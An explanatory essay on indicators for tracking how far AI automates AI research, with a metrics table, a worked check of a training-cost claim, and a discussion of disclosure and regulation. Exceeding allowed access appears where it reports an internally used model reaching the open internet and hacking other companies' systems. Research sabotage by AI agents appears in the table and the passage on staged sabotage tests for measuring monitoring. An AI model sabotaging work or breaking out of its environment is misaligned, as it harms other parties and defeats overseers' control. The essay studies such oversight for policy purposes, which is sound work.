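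*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It lists 14 indicators, covering broad abilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. It marks which are easy to collect now and which would be especially valuable. Only three are both: the length of task that AI can complete, measures of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions.

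Impressions get a high mark because they can answer questions other than how fast people work. The programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed, but a researcher who makes the same mistake can still tell an interviewer which tasks she no longer does herself.

CSET's ladder of benchmarks has four rungs: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. METR's November test, which asked models to design new evaluations, begins to cover the third. The ladder may still give little warning, because AI might reach the top rungs only shortly before it can do everything.

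More data may not settle the argument about where AI is heading. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side sees a limit to its intelligence and the other sees poor software that someone will soon fix. It would help if both sides wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds.

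The widest of the three lists comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models did the primary drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised their work. They call for standard indicators that analysts can update in real time, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes the economy within a few years. Their list covers the automation of AI research, as well as reasoning on unfamiliar problems, economic effects, investment in compute, and abilities that matter for national security.

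The three lists suit different users. Chan and colleagues' list is the best for judging whether a company still has its research under control. CSET's includes the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released, which anyone measuring acceleration needs to know. RAND's is the only one that would show whether AI is changing the wider economy. All three include AI's contribution to AI research, which is among the hardest things for outsiders to measure.

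### A short list, in pairs

The table below combines these proposals with commonly used measures. The last column gives the figure that best guards against each misreading.

| Metric | Question it answers | Commonest misreading | Who publishes it | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | How many people does the research take? | Fewer people means more automation | Mostly outside estimates | Spending on research compute |
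| Training time | How long did the run last? | A shorter run is more efficient | Some developers | Chip-hours and type of chip |
| Cost of the final run | What would it cost to repeat the run? | The model cost this much to develop | A few developers, Epoch AI | Total research spending |
| Training compute | How much computation did the run use? | More compute always means a better model | Epoch AI | Compute needed for a fixed score |
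| Price of a fixed score | How fast is an existing ability getting cheaper? | The best AI is getting cheaper | Epoch AI, academics | Cost of the best score |
| Benchmark score | How many of these tasks does the system solve? | It is this good at the whole subject | Developers, Epoch AI, ARC Prize | Harness, budget and a newer test |
| ECI | How do models from different years rank? | A score 10% higher means 10% more ability | Epoch AI | Scores by subject |
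| Time horizon | How long are the well-defined tasks it can finish? | It can work alone for this long | METR | Success rate on real work |
| Success rate on real work | How often do agents finish the jobs staff give them? | A rise means better agents | OpenAI, Google | Old jobs rerun with new agents |
| Share of research AI leads | How much of the work has moved to AI? | Research is faster by this much | Anthropic | Yearly gain on the ECI |
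| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How closely do people need to watch the agents? | Fewer reports means safer agents | Individual incidents only | Share of staged attempts caught |

The companion to the last metric is the share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring detects. To measure it, the company would tell an AI to sabotage experiments in a closed copy of the company's systems. Suppose reported incidents fall from 20 a year to 10, while the share of staged attempts caught falls from 80% to 40%. The true number of incidents would be about 25 in both years (20/0.8 and 10/0.4), and the reported drop would come from weaker monitoring. This estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which may be optimistic.

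### Ten people, two weeks, $5 million

Consider an invented announcement: "Ten people trained this model in two weeks for $5 million, and it beats last year's best."

Readers can check the time and the cost against each other. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the run would need about 7,400 chips. On H800s at the utilisation DeepSeek reported, the run would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the compute for DeepSeek-V3. The figures are plausible if the company had that many chips. If it had only 2,000, two weeks of full use would cost about $1.3 million, and the $5 million must include something else.

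| Part of the claim | What it supports | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten people" | Ten people ran the final training | Who prepared the data, code and experiments |
| "Two weeks" | The final run was short | How many chips it used, and how many runs failed first |
| "$5 million" | Someone with the same recipe could repeat the run for about this much | Whether it started from a model that someone else had trained |
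| "Beats last year's best" | It scored higher on at least one test | Which tests, how many tasks, which harness and budget |

Preparation could easily cost more than the run. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, ten of them cost about $385,000 for two weeks. If 100 people had spent the previous year preparing, they would have cost $100 million, 20 times the advertised figure. A small team might also have used AI agents in place of staff, and to tell whether it did, readers would need to know its spending on agents as well as its headcount.

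The starting point matters just as much. If the team further trained a free model that had cost another company $50 million, then the $5 million paid only for the improvement, and reaching the same level from scratch would cost about $55 million.

A new model that "beats" last year's best by 62% to 58% on a 500-task benchmark may be no better, because the margin of error on the gap is about six points.

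Suppose instead that the team trained the model from scratch, that it won clearly on several tests, and that last year's best model had cost $100 million to train. The cost of reaching that level would have fallen 20-fold in a year, to $5 million. That is normal for a company catching up with an existing model, since estimates for catching up run from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which predicts a cost of $1.7 million to $6.3 million. It looks like a breakthrough when compared with the usual estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year, which predicts $33 million. The announcement would then be good evidence that last year's abilities are spreading, but no evidence that the best models are improving faster.

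Even the date could change this verdict. Matching "last year's best" for $5 million would be remarkable in January, when it may be a few weeks old, but less so by December, when it is at least 11 months old.

### Who holds the data

Anyone who can buy access to a model can measure its abilities, which is how Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize can publish so much about them. Only the developer knows how it divides its compute, how its researchers spend their time and how often its agents fail, though outsiders can estimate some of this from job advertisements and financial accounts. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside groups write the surveys and time-tracking software, so that different companies answer the same questions.

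Companies have reasons to understate or overstate these figures. According to Chan and colleagues, a company might understate its automation because it fears government intervention. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may share selectively to attract investment. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by always discounting a company's claims.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A breakdown of a company's compute shows rivals how much it has and how productively it uses it, and many leading developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. A list of what agents may do without approval could help an attacker. Tracking software also intrudes on staff. Explaining what speeds up research may help others speed up too, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment.

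Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) respond to the commercial objection to disclosure in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They think most leading companies in the US and China already know the general facts about how training works, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They argue that the public interest in a company's own automation figures outweighs the commercial harm of publishing them, but they would still let companies keep their newest breakthroughs secret. Their first point is plausible for well-known methods, but outsiders can't check what rivals know.

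### Should the law require it?

Fist and colleagues would keep publication of these metrics voluntary and limit companies' legal duties to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. Existing law does little even in these areas. They note that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The US government proposed a regular reporting duty for AI developers in September 2024 but never finalised it.

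OpenAI publicly favours openness. In September 2026 it argued that people need to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside companies, as well as the specific risks and incidents. Fortune (2026) described the report as unusually granular. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) compared shared standards for AI developers to building codes and fire standards. But unlike a builder, who must follow the whole fire code, a company that supports openness can still choose which figures to release.

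Voluntary reporting produced a lot of information in 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each measure something different, so nobody can tell which company has automated the most. Sarma and colleagues describe the reluctance to share as a collective action problem, because a company that reports alone takes a risk that its rivals avoid. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage. The case for requiring a few figures with shared definitions is therefore stronger than Fist and colleagues acknowledge.

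A badly designed reporting duty could make things worse. Some people with government experience told the CSET workshop that companies already share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could give company lawyers more say over what is released, and could lock outdated measures into law. They suggest that companies might give governments the details and the public a summary.

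Publishing only industry totals, which Chan and colleagues suggest, protects secrets less well than it seems to, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. If five report, each can learn the combined figure for the other four.

Required figures also need checking. Fist and colleagues want the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, to have at least $84 million a year and to place its own staff inside AI companies. They also describe a disagreement that shows why access matters. In August 2026 Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's public data showed no recent speed-up. METR saw more evidence from inside the company but could publish only part of it. Future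 agreements should list in advance some figures that the company may not remove.

### When the list becomes a target

The main objection to any fixed list is Goodhart's law. If a regulator watched the share of research that AI leads, for example, a company could lower it by having staff approve steps they didn't really check.

Tracking defects alongside the share of work led by AI makes that share harder to understate. A company could make the share look smaller by having people approve work without properly reviewing it, but defects would keep turning up in that work. The company would then have to miscount the defects too, and an inspector could check its count by reviewing a random sample of the work.

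The tests need regular replacement because they can become outdated within months. Sarma and colleagues recommend a portfolio of tests that stop being useful at different rates, including some with secret questions and some with new questions every month. In April 2026, their indicator table gave FrontierMath as an example of a benchmark on which the best models were still well below expert level. By September, Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part. If a law had named FrontierMath in the spring, it would have required the use of a saturated test by autumn.

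A law could instead name the question, such as how much AI research runs without human direction, and let a technical body choose the measure. Before each change of measure, that body would have to run the old and new tests on the same models, as METR did when it re-measured 14 models in January. Otherwise, results from before and after the change couldn't be compared. Counts such as chip-hours don't need to be replaced, because they have no maximum score.

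Some metrics are also worth trying to improve. A regulator would want a company to work on catching a larger share of staged sabotage, as long as someone outside the company keeps inventing new kinds.
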